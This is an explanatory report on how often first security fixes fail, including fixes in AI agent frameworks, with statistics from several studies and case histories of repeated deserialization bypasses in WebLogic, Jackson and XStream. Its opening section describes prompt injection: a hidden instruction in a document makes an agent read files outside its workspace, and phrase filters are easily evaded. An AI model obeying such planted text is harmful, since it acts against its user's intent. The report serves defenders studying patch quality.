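# How often first fixes for AI agent vulnerabilities fail, and why

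## What counts as a failed first fix

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on somebody's behalf, for example by reading files, searching databases, running scripts or sending messages. Most developers build agents on an agent framework, such as Semantic Kernel, LangChain or CrewAI, which connects the model to tools such as a shell, files, web pages or other programs. These frameworks have security flaws, and their maintainers publish fixes. After some fixes, an attacker can still use a slightly different route to do what the fix was supposed to prevent. It is hard to find out how often this happens, partly because people who measure it count different things under similar names.

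### From a model's output to a dangerous operation

A framework works in a loop. The developer registers tools, each with a name and parameters, and the framework passes the list of tools to the model with the user's request. The model replies with a structured call naming one tool and giving values for its parameters. Ordinary code then parses the reply, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. If a user asks for a summary of a contract, the model calls the file-reading tool with the contract's file name and receives the text.

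That text is now part of the model's input. If someone has hidden an instruction in the contract to fetch a different file, the model may fetch it. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, page or message as if it were its user's instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how models work. A database engine handles a query differently from the data inside it, so programmers can keep the two apart. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away completely, and that designers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into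 misusing its privileges.

Protection therefore has to come from the code around the model. After finding flaws in its own framework, Semantic Kernel, Microsoft (2026) explained that the model had worked as intended when it turned language into tool calls, and that the weakness was in tools that accepted the result without checking it. It advises developers to assume that an attacker controls any tool parameter the model can influence. OWASP, a security non-profit, similarly advises treating the model like any other user and validating what it passes on (*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*).

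The operations at the end of the loop are mostly familiar. A tool may run a shell command or open a file. It may deserialize stored or received data, turning it back into live program objects, which can run code if the data is hostile. It may also evaluate a template or an expression, which allows template injection, where the evaluator runs hostile text as code.

A repair to a framework is easier to judge than a repair to a model because the framework's maintainer can usually write down the security rule, such as "this agent opens files only in its workspace folder", and enforce it in ordinary code. Developers who patch a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse) are trying to shape behaviour that nobody can specify exactly.

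### From report to patch, advisory and CVE

Usually, a researcher finds a way to break such a rule, writes a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the attack works) and sends it privately to the maintainer. The maintainer writes a patch while the researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period. The maintainer then publishes a new release and an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability that lists the affected and fixed versions. The flaw normally also gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the organisations that assign these numbers, which are often the software makers themselves. The rules list notification, an embargo, a coordinated date and an advisory as common elements of disclosure, but the programme does not require any particular policy.

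A patch tends to come out shortly before the advisory announcing the vulnerability. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) found in *x.js*, a collection of vulnerabilities in packages for the JavaScript platform Node.js, that the median gap between patched release and advisory has been one to five days since 2023. Once the patch is out for open-source software, anyone can compare the old code with the new and look for what the maintainer missed.

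### The definition and the four causes

A first fix is the first released change that a maintainer says removes a vulnerability. It has failed if an attacker could still break the same security rule afterwards, or if the change introduced a new vulnerability.

Only a released fix can count as a failed first fix, which excludes many cases. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examines 1,646 CVE records that list more than one patch. The most common reason for the extra patches was harmless, since the maintainer only had to apply the same repair to another branch or project. The paper classes 641 records as incomplete fixes, but in 336 of the 518 with a reported time span, the last patch came within a day of the first. Many of those corrections presumably came before any user had installed the first patch. A fix that the maintainer announces as a stopgap does not count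 either, because nobody has declared the flaw gone.

"The same security rule" matters even more because it requires a fix to do more than stop the reported attack. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) defines a correct patch as one that no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability. Maddie Stone, a researcher on that team, also wanted patches to be comprehensive, meaning that they cover the other ways to reach the same flaw. In a blog post quoted by Dark Reading, she said that vendors often block only the path used in the exploit sample. A first fix that blocks only that path has failed, even if it stops the sample.

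Fixes fail for four main reasons. Suppose the rule is that an agent may read only files in its workspace folder, and a hostile document can make it read files outside that folder.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow check | The fix blocks the reported input but not other inputs with the same effect | The file tool refuses the path in the report and accepts the same location written another way |
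| Missed code path | The fix guards the reported route to a dangerous operation and leaves another route open | The reading tool checks the folder, while the search tool opens the same files unchecked |
| New defect | The fix itself introduces a bug | The new check crashes on an empty file name, so any sender of a document can stop the agent |
| Missing from the release | The version announced as fixed does not contain a working fix | The advisory names version 2.4.1, which the maintainer built from the old code |

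None of these failures is specific to agents. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 26 cases in the Linux kernel and sorted them similarly. Some developers had misread the symptoms of a crash, some had overlooked similar modules, and some had made a new mistake in the patch. In one case of a missed code path, the developers corrected several file systems and forgot one. Qi and colleagues describe a narrow kernel check that capped a number but allowed negative values, and a new defect in which a check on device names rejected most valid names. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) showed that the agent framework PraisonAI has had both a missed code path and an advisory that named a release without the guard.

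The type of repair affects how a fix is likely to fail. A blocklist refuses input known to be bad, so it is prone to being too narrow a check, and an attacker can get past it with any bad input the maintainer didn't think of. An allowlist accepts only input known to be good, which is safer but protects only the routes where it is applied. A structural fix changes the design to remove or isolate the dangerous operation instead of filtering its input. Parameterised queries, David C's example of a defence against SQL injection, are a structural fix because the database engine cannot read the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. Filters that search prompts for suspicious phrases are much weaker, since an attacker can rephrase without limit.

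### Regressions and variants

A flaw can return even if the first fix worked. In a regression, a later change undoes the fix, perhaps years afterwards when someone tidies up the code. An investigator needs the project's history to tell a regression from a fix that never worked, because the newest patch alone doesn't show the difference. Stone (2022) went through the change log behind CVE-2022-22620, a browser flaw that attackers were already using, and found that the bug had been fixed before and then reintroduced.

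Variants are harder to classify. A variant is a later vulnerability with the same underlying mistake as an earlier, patched one. Stone (2022) recommends establishing the root cause of every bug that comes in and then looking for variants. Only some variants are failed first fixes. If the file tool is patched but the search tool still reads files outside the workspace, the declared rule is still broken and the fix has failed. If the same programmer made the same kind of mistake in an unrelated database tool, the fix to the file tool may still be sound. Cases in between depend on how broadly one reads the advisory. A maintainer who announces a fix to "path handling in the reading tool" has promised less than one who announces that the agent can no longer leave its folder, and two honest researchers could classify the same remaining bug differently.

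### Four rates that people confuse

The deficiency rate is the share of fixes that someone later finds deficient. To measure it, a researcher follows a set of fixes over time and counts the failures. The standard example is *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which covers more than 4,000 fixes in 682 projects. Anyone deciding how far to trust a new patch needs this rate.

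The follow-up share is the proportion of new CVEs in a given period that trace back to an earlier fix. Afonso and colleagues published a looser measure, the share of advisories that repeat a class of flaw already patched in the same package, which reached 45% in 2026. They warn that the later advisory may concern different code from the earlier one, so their figure includes variants elsewhere in the package as well as failed fixes.

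The attack share is the proportion of flaws exploited by attackers that are variants of previously patched ones. The samples are small (Project Zero counted 24 exploited flaws for 2020), and attackers do not choose flaws at random. An incompletely fixed flaw takes them less work to exploit, so this share would probably be high even if most fixes were good.

The retest rate is the share of fixes that fail when someone runs the known exploit against the fixed version. Afonso and colleagues found a rate of roughly one in ten, though they note that some advisories may have listed the wrong version as fixed. Either way, a user who installs the listed version is still vulnerable. Retests can also miss failed fixes. A tool that crashes on every input will look fixed, so Garware accepts a clean result only if a permitted action succeeds in the same run. Replaying the known exploit also doesn't test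 other inputs or other routes.

Suppose the maintainers of some invented agent frameworks release 100 first fixes during 2024. By the end of 2026, outsiders have shown that 20 of them failed. Eight used too narrow a check, seven missed a code path, two introduced a new defect, and three were missing from the release. A laboratory replayed every original exploit the day after each release, but it caught only the three missing fixes because the other 17 did stop the reported attack. During 2025 and 2026, the same frameworks received 40 new CVEs, 12 of them for failed fixes. The maintainers repaired the other eight failures quietly or under the old CVE number. Attackers used five flaws in those two years, three of which were variants of flaws patched in 2024.

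| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retest rate | 3 of 100 fixes | 3% |
| Deficiency rate | 20 of 100 fixes | 20% |
| Follow-up share | 12 of 40 new CVEs | 30% |
| Attack share | 3 of 5 attacked flaws | 60% |

Any of these figures could be reported as "the share of fixes that fail", but only the 20% measures that. The others can also change while the fixes stay the same. If a large audit had found 80 additional, unrelated flaws, the follow-up share would have dropped from 30% to 10%. If ten of the 40 CVEs were variants elsewhere in the same packages, a count by class of flaw would give 22 of 40, or 55%. Reclassifying a single attacked flaw shifts the attack share by 20 points.

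### Two biases in the counting

Even the deficiency rate includes only failures that have been found, which takes time. If eight of the 20 failures in the example were public by the end of 2024, a study done then would have reported 8%. Liu and colleagues found that most of the bad kernel fixes were discovered after 50 to 200 days, and one spelling mistake lasted 1,564 days. A fair comparison covers the same length of time for every fix, for example by counting only failures found in the first 180 days and leaving out any fix newer than that.

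In the data of Afonso and colleagues, repeat advisories since 2025 followed the previous one of the same class by a median of 11 days in AI agents and tools, compared with 2.8 years in other libraries. Heavy scrutiny probably explains part of the difference. But a one-year-old package cannot show a three-year gap, so any slow failures in agent frameworks have not had time to enter the median. The short median therefore doesn't establish that agent frameworks need less waiting.

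The other bias comes from record-keeping. Under the CVE Program's rules, numbers belong to vulnerabilities, not fixes. When a fix is incomplete, the numbering authority may assign a new CVE or reuse the old one. It should explain how entries relate where that is useful, but the explanation may be in the description or the reference links, so researchers often have to read prose to find the connection. Under the same rules, bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detection techniques should generally not count as vulnerabilities, so a prompt-injection filter could fail many times without receiving a CVE.

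Researchers disagree about whether CVE records list the later patch that corrects a failed fix. Qi and colleagues found 641 records that list an incomplete fix along with a further patch. Liu and colleagues, who searched 17 databases for words such as "incomplete" to assemble their 26 cases, wrote that a CVE's reference links never include the corrective patch, which is too strong given those records. But the 641 records cover only cases where someone recorded the correction, and those corrections came quickly, which suggests that slower ones are filed under another CVE number or under none. Qi and colleagues also quote a maintainer who said "I don't care much about the bookkeeping" when declining to correct a wrong link.

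A change in the rules for assigning CVEs can make it look as if patching has improved. Qi and colleagues found no CVE issued after 2020 in which the first patch introduced a new vulnerability and a later patch on the same record fixed it. They link this to the CVE Program's growing emphasis on when to assign a new number. Developers probably still make this mistake, but the second flaw now gets its own CVE, so a count based on single records misses it.

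## Failure rates of security fixes in ordinary software, 2011–2026

Researchers measured how often fixes in ordinary software were faulty long before agent frameworks existed. Their figures range from about 3% to more than 25%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

### From bug fixes to security fixes

The first studies measured deficiency rates for fixes to bugs of every kind, not just security bugs. Gu and colleagues (2010) found a rate of 9% in three Java projects. Yin and colleagues (2011) found that 15% to 25% of the fixes they examined in operating-system code were faulty. Park and colleagues (2012) found that more than a quarter of fixes in three open-source projects needed a further patch.

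Security fixes could fail more or less often than that. They may fail more often because, unlike most other bug fixes, they have to hold against people who are looking for a way around them. But they are also smaller, which may make them safer. Li and Paxson found that the median security fix changed 7 lines of code, against 16 for other bug fixes. They compared the failure rate they measured with Yin and Gu's, but could not tell which type of fix was riskier because their method missed some failures.

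That method started from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that adds detail to CVE entries. Li and Paxson took 3,094 CVEs whose entries linked to a commit, or saved code change, that fixed the vulnerability. Developers who get a fix wrong usually commit another one, so Li and Paxson looked for CVEs with several commits. The database alone listed more than one commit in the same project for 11.5% of the CVEs. They then searched each project's change log for commits that mentioned the CVE number or the identifier of the original fix, which raised the share to 22.0%, or 682 CVEs.

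Several commits for one vulnerability don't prove that the first fix failed. In 242 cases the developers made all the commits within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson treated those as a single fix. They read the code for a random sample of 50 of the remaining 440 cases. In 26 the first fix was incomplete, and in 17 it introduced a new error. The 440 cases made up 14.2% of all the CVEs, so the sample implies that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors.

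Counting each faulty fix once, 39 of the 50 sampled fixes were faulty, which comes to 11% of all fixes in the study. Liu and colleagues cite the study for a figure of 12%, but adding the rates of incomplete and harmful fixes to get that figure counts four cases twice, because they were both. Li and Paxson also counted any new error as harmful, not only new vulnerabilities, so the comparable figure for this report lies somewhere between 7% and 11%. With a sample of 50, chance alone could put the true share of incomplete fixes anywhere from about 5% to 9%.

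Li and Paxson thought their estimates were more likely too low than too high. Their search missed any correction whose commit message mentioned neither the CVE nor the earlier commit. It also missed failures that nobody had found by the end of 2016. There could be many of these, because incomplete fixes in the sample took a median of 181.5 days to correct. Harmful fixes were easier to notice and took a median of 33 days.

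### Searching the code for later corrections

In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) of Korea University used a program instead of manual reading to examine 8,100 patches from 2,538 projects. For each patch, the program searched the project's history for a later commit that, at the same place in the same function, removed a line the patch had added or restored a line it had deleted.

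They found such a commit for 476 patches (5.9%) and called those patches unreliable. But many of the later commits only tidied the code or repaired a compilation error. Only 239 patches (3.0%) had a security-related correction, and that test was also loose, since a commit message containing "fix" or "bug" was enough to pass it.

The program must also have missed many failures. Before running it, Woo and colleagues examined 236 corrections that CVE entries described as repairs to an incomplete fix. Only 72% of them changed the same lines as the first patch. The rest changed other lines or other functions, as one would expect when the first fix had missed a code path. The team also excluded these known failures from the 476. The deficiency rates of 5.9% and 3.0% therefore cover only hidden failures whose corrections changed the same lines as the first patch.

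One known case is Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications. In 2018 its developers used a blocklist to stop hostile links from running commands, but the blocklist was case-sensitive, so they had to publish a second fix under a new CVE number.

Three projects (the Linux kernel, the remote-desktop program rdesktop and the image library ImageMagick) accounted for 332 of the 476 unreliable patches. More than 90% of the unreliable patches were in C or C++ projects, although those languages supplied only 55% of the sample, so roughly 10% of C and C++ patches were unreliable, compared with roughly 1% of the rest. Many of the unreliable patches were for memory errors, while only five of 1,034 patches for cross-site scripting, a common flaw in web pages, were unreliable. Woo and colleagues suggest that developers know the remedy for cross-site scripting well enough to apply it properly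 the first time.

The 1% figure is not a reliable guide to agent frameworks, even though developers write most of them in Python or JavaScript. A program that detects only rewritten lines will do badly on flaws where fixes usually fail by leaving a second route unguarded.

Woo and colleagues matched the 476 patches to 557 later corrections, only 86 of which (15.4%) appeared in vulnerability databases. Developers who copy code from other projects are therefore unlikely to learn that a patch was faulty. The team found 302 incompletely patched pieces of code in the latest versions of 95 popular projects.

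The 15.4% is a disclosure share, but it is easily confused with a failure rate of 15.5% that circulates in security writing. Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025) states that 15.5% of security patches need subsequent fixes, then discusses the study of 8,100 patches in the next paragraph. The 15.5% matches a figure in Zaman's master's thesis at Washington State University, *Understanding the Validity of Real-world Security Patches* (2024), and does not come from Korea University. The thesis covers 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects, the same counts as in Li and Paxson's dataset. Zaman describes 15.5% as "unreliable" vulnerabilities that persisted for a long time before someone fixed them, and puts incorrect patches at 4.15%. The 15.5% is a deficiency rate, but it probably comes from a second analysis of the 2017 data, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation that failures are common.

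*Unveiling the Characteristics and Impact of Security Patch Evolution* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger number. Xie and colleagues followed the patches for 1,046 CVEs in ten C and C++ projects and found that developers later changed the patched code in more than 81.1% of cases, and within 90 days in 29.6%. Neither figure is one of the four rates. Both count direct changes to the patch and indirect ones, where a developer altered surrounding code that affects it. In one example, a developer of the network tool tcpdump edited a 2015 patch twice in 2017, and in 2020 the original author deleted the patched line after adding a different check. Developers change maintained software all the time, so a later edit does not by itself show that the fix failed.

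Xie and colleagues also show that later edits can create new vulnerabilities. In 93.2% of cases, someone other than the original author had changed the code, and that person may not know that an odd-looking condition is there to stop an attack. If the original patch worked, a vulnerability introduced by a later edit would be a regression, not a failed first fix.

### Counting from CVE records

The largest count is by Qi and colleagues, who collected all 25,113 CVEs in the NVD as of May 2025 that linked to an open-source patch. Three researchers classified by hand the 1,646 that listed more than one patch. They found 641 records with an incomplete fix and 119 with a fix that introduced a bug. The other categories did not involve defective patches. The largest group, with 830 records, had separate patches for different branches or projects. Another 128 combined a fix with documentation or tests,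 30 had patches for several places in one branch, and 16 had a temporary workaround followed by a proper fix.

A record can belong to both of the last two groups, so between 641 and 760 records contain a defective patch, or 2.6% to 3.0% of 25,113. This deficiency rate is a minimum because it counts a failure only if someone found the problem, wrote another patch and added that patch to the same CVE record. Li and Paxson note that NVD analysts are unlikely to keep following a CVE after publishing it, and their search of the change logs nearly doubled the number of CVEs with several commits.

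Slow corrections seem especially likely to be missing from the CVE records. Among incomplete fixes that took more than a day to correct, 80% of those in the CVE records had their last patch within 30 days, whereas the median time to correction in Li and Paxson's sample was half a year.

The 3% still includes patches that probably never reached users. Counting only the records in which the last patch came more than a day after the first leaves 182 incomplete fixes and 49 that introduced bugs. That is about 1% of all the CVEs, the safer minimum for failed first fixes.

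Qi and colleagues write that a vulnerability report often describes a single attack path, so the maintainer patches that path and discovers the others later. Inexperience does not seem to explain the worst mistakes, in which the first patch introduced a new vulnerability. Founders, core developers or early collaborators of the project wrote almost all of those patches. A fix can also have several patches even though none of them failed. ImageMagick's maintainers support three versions at once, and one in 3.2 of its vulnerability fixes has several patches, compared with one in 17.8 for Linux. Judging the quality of the two projects' fixes by these rates would therefore be misleading.

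Qi and colleagues also tested whether software could spot an inadequate first patch. They trained seven vulnerability-detection models on ordinary single-patch cases, then tested them on code from before and after the final fix. The models' accuracies ranged from 43% to 49%, while labelling everything as vulnerable would have scored 57%. One model, CodeBERT, caught 39% of flaws in ordinary code but only 10% of those left behind by an incomplete fix. The models often classified the original, partly fixed and fully fixed versions of a function the same way, presumably because the versions differ by only a few lines.

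Tools that search for copies of known vulnerable code did somewhat better. Given the first patch, FIRE, the better of two such tools, found 52% of the other places that needed one, compared with 90% in its developers' own tests. Qi and colleagues left out large language models, which might have seen the answers in training, so these results are little guide to how well current models could work as reviewers. Models are still unreliable at writing patches. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), only 26% of their patches removed the flaw without doing other damage.

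### Failed fixes in the Linux kernel

The 26 kernel cases that Liu and colleagues collected don't provide a failure rate, because the team found them by keyword search. The sample size is easy to misquote because the paper also mentions more than 300 search results, 1,615 kernel CVEs that the team scanned with a tool, and over 2,650 known kernel flaws. The analysis of causes uses only the 26 cases, which cover 52 CVEs. The team finished the work by August 2022, although the paper appeared in November 2025.

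In 11 of the 26 cases, the developers failed to repair every instance of the flaw, and in the other 15 they repaired it improperly or introduced a new one. Most of the faulty patches were short, so complexity is a poor explanation for the failures.

Liu and colleagues then searched for fixes that had overlooked a similar module, one of the root causes they had identified. Using a tool that recognises patterns in fixes, they found two incomplete kernel fixes that nobody had reported. Woo and colleagues' program had flagged 152 kernel patches, including some that developers had merely tidied. Both results suggest that searching for the word "incomplete" finds only a small share of incomplete fixes.

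In May 2026, a new defect in the Linux kernel came to light within days of the patch that led to it, much faster than the 50 to 200 days usual in Liu and colleagues' sample. On 7 May, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. Maintainers merged a patch for one of the flaws into the main kernel the next day. As Antiy's *Fragment Amnesia* explains, the patch marked network data that shared memory with files and made the kernel check for that mark before decrypting the data in place. But an older function for merging pieces of network data dropped the mark, so the check could miss the data it was meant to catch. On 13 May, another researcher, William Bowling, disclosed the resulting flaw as Fragnesia.

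People close to the case describe Fragnesia differently. Bowling's team called it a separate bug with its own patch, in the disclosure quoted in James's *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026). Kim said that the Dirty Frag patch had "accidentally activated" it, according to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*. Antiy takes a middle position, that the merging bug dated from 2013 but became exploitable only when the patch made the kernel depend on the mark. On that account, the patch created a new vulnerability out of harmless old code, so it was a failed first fix. One could also call the failure a missed code path, because the new check did not cover data that had gone through the merging function.

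Fragnesia has its own CVE number, so a count like Qi and colleagues' could easily miss it. It was also found within a week, when the kernel's network code was under intense scrutiny and Bowling had an AI auditing tool to help him. With less scrutiny, the same mistake might have lasted for years.

### Running the attack again

Researchers can test a fix directly instead of waiting for a correction to appear. Afonso and colleagues were able to test 906 of the 947 Node.js vulnerabilities that had a patch available. The known exploit still worked after the patch in 94 cases (10.4%). When the team repeated the test on the newest release of each package, two packages were still vulnerable, even though every advisory listed that release as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

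The highest failure rate comes from the records of AppSec Labs, a security-testing firm. *We checked 1,237 fixes. One in four was not fixed* covers fixes that the firm's clients sent back for checking between October 2021 and August 2026. Of the 1,159 fixes that received a definite verdict, 307 (26.5%) failed: 176 were not fixed and 131 were only partly fixed. This is a retest rate, but a stricter one than Afonso and colleagues', because the testers also noticed when a client had fixed the web address in the report but left neighbouring addresses vulnerable. AppSec Labs calls this the most common form of partial fix. Its other explanations are a second route to the same code (a missed code path) and a firewall rule that blocks only the reported attack (a narrow check).

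The firm also writes that only 42% of fixes were correct when first checked, but this figure should be treated with more caution. Its table of first verdicts covers 1,170 fixes, of which 524 passed, 309 failed wholly or partly, and 337 were "mitigated but not verified". In the final verdicts, 846 passed and only six were in the mitigated group, while the number of failures barely changed. AppSec Labs attributes the improvement to second and third attempts. But by its own count, 1,081 of the 1,237 fixes closed after a single retest, so at most 156 had a second, too few to explain 322 extra passes. Many of the mitigated fixes may have been sound from the start.

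Clients also chose which findings to submit for retesting, and they submitted 1,237 of 4,956. The median organisation had 19% of its findings checked, and 28 clients with at least ten findings never asked for a retest. Clients who ask may be more careful than average, or they may be submitting the fixes they doubt. These were also private repairs to individual companies' websites, which differ from public releases that a maintainer has announced as fixed.

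### Why the figures differ

| Study | What counted as a failure | Share | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | A person reading the code judged the first fix faulty | 7% incomplete, 11% including new errors | Deficiency |
| Woo and colleagues | A later commit reworked the same lines, apparently for security | 3.0% | Deficiency |
| Qi and colleagues | The CVE record lists a defective patch and a correction | Up to 3.0%, or about 1% if the correction took over a day | Deficiency (minimum) |
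| Afonso and colleagues | The known exploit works on the version listed as fixed | 10.4% | Retest |
| AppSec Labs | The fix did not pass the firm's final check | 26.5% | Retest |

The studies behind these deficiency rates differ mainly in how hard the researchers looked. Qi and colleagues relied on CVE records. Woo and colleagues compared code automatically but recognised only one pattern of correction. Li and Paxson searched the change logs and then read the code, and they got the highest rate even though they started with the fewest CVEs. Their estimate is the most useful of the three for judging how often a first fix fails, despite its age and its sample of 50.

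The samples differ too. The older studies mostly cover memory errors and other flaws in long-lived C projects, while Afonso and colleagues studied JavaScript packages and four types of flaw that resemble those in agent frameworks. Woo and colleagues' figures imply a failure rate of about 1% outside C and C++, while retesting the JavaScript packages gave a rate of 10.4%. Wrong version numbers in the advisories may explain some of that gap, but cases the automatic search missed probably explain more.

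Afonso and colleagues' retest rate is about as high as the highest deficiency rate in the table, although a retest that only replays the known exploit should give a lower rate than a deficiency study of the same fixes. This is partly because they tested different software from the deficiency studies and because some advisories were wrong. It is probably also because deficiency studies only count failures that somebody noticed, and for many fixes nobody has checked.

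## Repeated bypasses in deserialization and template injection, 2013–2026

The rates above are averages over many kinds of flaw. In deserialization and template injection, maintainers have often had to fix the same flaw three or more times. The well-known cases show why blocklists keep failing against these flaws and how long maintainers took to replace them. They can't be used to estimate how often a first fix fails, because people best remember the flaws that needed the most fixes.

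### How stored data can run code

A Java program can save an object, or send it to another program, by writing out the name of the object's class and the values of its fields. To deserialize this data, a program reads the class name, creates an object of that class and fills in the fields, then does the same for every object nested inside. Some classes need to do extra work during this process. A hash table, for example, calls a method on every entry to recalculate where it belongs.

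An attacker who supplies the data therefore chooses which classes the program loads, and some of those classes' methods run automatically on values the attacker chose. Most of these methods are harmless, but one may call a method on another object in the data, which calls another, until one runs a system command. Researchers call this a gadget chain, and each class in it a gadget. The code is already on the server, so the attacker sends only names and values. Checking the type of the finished object doesn't help, since the methods have run by then.

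The obvious fix is to block the classes used in known attacks, but this works only if every possible gadget chain contains at least one blocked class. Installing another library can make a complete blocklist incomplete, because the library's classes are allowed by default and may form new chains with each other or with classes already installed. An allowlist is safe as long as nobody can build a chain entirely from permitted classes, and installing a library doesn't add to those classes.

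One version of Oracle's WebLogic server loaded 874 library files by default, while Oracle's first blocklist for WebLogic had six entries. Library maintainers are in a worse position than Oracle because they don't know which other libraries are on a user's machine. For example, OSV's *GHSA-mx7p-6679-8g3q* (2019), an entry in an open vulnerability database, covers a flaw in the Java library Jackson that matters only if the application also includes a particular database connection library.

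### WebLogic's binary protocols

WebLogic, Oracle's server for large corporate Java applications, exchanges serialized objects with its clients over two network protocols, T3 and IIOP. On 6 November 2015, Stephen Breen of FoxGlove Security published working attacks on WebLogic and several similar products. Four days later, Oracle issued an alert for CVE-2015-4852, which let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Oracle released patches on 25 November.

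The security company Tenable tested Oracle's patches. As Tenable's *[R1] Oracle WebLogic ClassFilter.class ServerChannelInputStream Bypass Java Deserialization Remote Code Execution* explains, Oracle had applied its six-entry blocklist at three places where WebLogic deserialized objects. This stopped Breen's exploit, but one of WebLogic's messaging classes opened a new stream for the data inside it and deserialized that data without checking the list. Tenable reported this missed code path on 8 December, 13 days after the patches came out. Oracle released a fix on 19 April 2016 under a new number, CVE-2016-0638.

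Later fixes failed because the blocklist was incomplete. Tenable found that it blocked the original attack tools, and even a new gadget chain published in February 2016, but not an object used for remote calls between Java programs. Oracle fixed that gap in January 2017 as CVE-2017-3248. According to DZone's *Oracle WebLogic RCE Deserialization Vulnerability (CVE-2018-2628)*, Oracle fixed CVE-2018-2628, another T3 flaw, in April 2018, again with a blocklist, and researchers soon bypassed it. Oracle released a fix for CVE-2020-2555 in January 2020 and had to patch a bypass of it three months later.

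Oracle also had to maintain a separate list for each supported version of WebLogic. Its October 2020 updates blocked a newly reported class in one version but not in another with the same flaw. Oracle added the class to the second version's list in January 2021, under a separate CVE number.

By then Oracle was slowly changing its approach. In April 2021, it added dynamic blocklists, which administrators can update while the server is running. This shortens the wait for a new entry but doesn't block gadgets that nobody has reported. According to Oracle's *Allowlist For WebLogic Server*, the July 2021 update added an allowlist to WebLogic 14.1.1. Version 12.2.1.4 got one in October. The allowlist is still optional. Oracle's *Lock Down WebLogic Server* calls it more secure, but the server uses blocklists by default. Oracle tells customers to install each update promptly, partly because updates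 may add classes to the blocklist.

### WebLogic's XML requests

WebLogic also accepted serialized objects as XML in web requests. It read them with XMLDecoder, a standard Java component that can create objects of almost any class and call their methods. Trend Micro's *Remediating an RCE (CVE-2019-2729) in Oracle WebLogic* warns developers not to use XMLDecoder with untrusted input.

In April 2017, Oracle responded to CVE-2017-3506 in WebLogic by adding a blocklist of dangerous XML elements. That October, it had to fix CVE-2017-10271 in the same component. In April 2019 it added another element to the blocklist, because CVE-2019-2725 could be exploited with an element the list had missed. Less than two months later, Oracle had to address CVE-2019-2729, because yet another element had the same effect on an older version of Java that WebLogic 10.3.6 included by default.

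All three of those fixes were narrow checks. The fourth, on 18 June 2019, was an allowlist that accepted a few elements and limited their attributes. Oracle took a little over two years to adopt an allowlist here, much less time than with T3. This was probably because the XML requests carried only context information, such as details that one service passes to the next, so Oracle could write the whole list itself. Over T3, customers send objects of classes they wrote themselves, and Oracle can't know the names of those classes.

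### Jackson and XStream

Jackson is a widely used Java library for converting between objects and JSON, a text format for data. Usually the developer specifies in the program which class to create. If the developer turns on an option called default typing, the class is named in the JSON instead, which exposes the application to the same attacks as Java's own serialization.

The first widely known flaw of this kind was CVE-2017-7525. Jackson's maintainers blocked the classes involved, then blocked more as researchers found them. IBM's *Polymorphic deserialization with jackson-databind in the XOM* counts nearly 30 further CVEs, one for each new gadget class. According to Jackson's maintainers, these flaws put an application at risk only if it accepts JSON from untrusted senders, turns on default typing or an equivalent, includes a third-party library with a suitable gadget, and uses Jackson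 2.9 or earlier.

Failed first fixes are hard to count for Jackson because the result depends on what each fix was meant to do. The first fix and nearly 30 others failed if the goal was to stop untrusted JSON from running code, but nearly all of them worked if each was meant only to block one class. The first standard is more useful to someone running an application, who cares whether the attack still works. Jackson's 30 CVEs don't show that its maintainers were worse at patching than those of a product with four, because much of the difference comes from the decision to give each gadget its own CVE.

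Jackson 2.10, released in September 2019, introduced a validator that developers can configure with an allowlist of classes. Tomitribe's *CVE-2019-14893* states that this "fully mitigates" one of the earlier flaws. That was true of the known gadgets, but the validator had holes that took almost seven years to come to light. OSV's *CVE-2026-54512* (2026) describes a bypass through generic types, which take another type as a parameter, such as a list of customers. OSV's *CVE-2026-54513* (2026) describes another through arrays. Both affected every release line back to 2.10.0. The maintainers shipped fixes on 4 June 2026, according to HeroDevs, which sells support for old software, and release lines that the project has retired have no free fix.

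These were code paths where Jackson didn't apply the developer's allowlist to every type named in the data, so even a sensible allowlist could fail. The maintainers fixed a further typing flaw later in 2026, but it seems less serious. OSV's *CVE-2026-83557* notes that no known class would let an attacker run code through it by deserialization alone, and that it doesn't affect the newer way of turning on default typing, which requires a validator. Three known holes in seven years is still far better than nearly 30 CVEs, although researchers may also have spent less time on the validator than on the blocklist.

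XStream, a library that converts objects to XML, took longer to make the same change. Its first such flaw was CVE-2013-7285. Early in 2014 the maintainers added a security framework that let developers set an allowlist, but by default it still allowed all types except those known to be dangerous. Release 1.4.10 reintroduced the original flaw for anyone who hadn't configured the framework, and the maintainers fixed that regression in 1.4.11.

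The blocklist failed repeatedly between November 2020 and August 2021, when XStream needed five security releases. The accompanying notices all told users relying on the default blocklist to upgrade, and said that those who had set up a minimal allowlist were unaffected. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-21345*, for instance, tells the first group to upgrade to at least 1.4.16. The maintainers abandoned the default blocklist in version 1.4.18 because "it cannot be secured for general purpose", according to their advisory, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

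XStream had therefore offered a sound defence for more than seven years before making it the default. Developers who read the security documentation had little to worry about during the 2020 and 2021 releases, while everyone else depended on the maintainers learning of each gadget before attackers did.

### Web Help Desk and SharePoint

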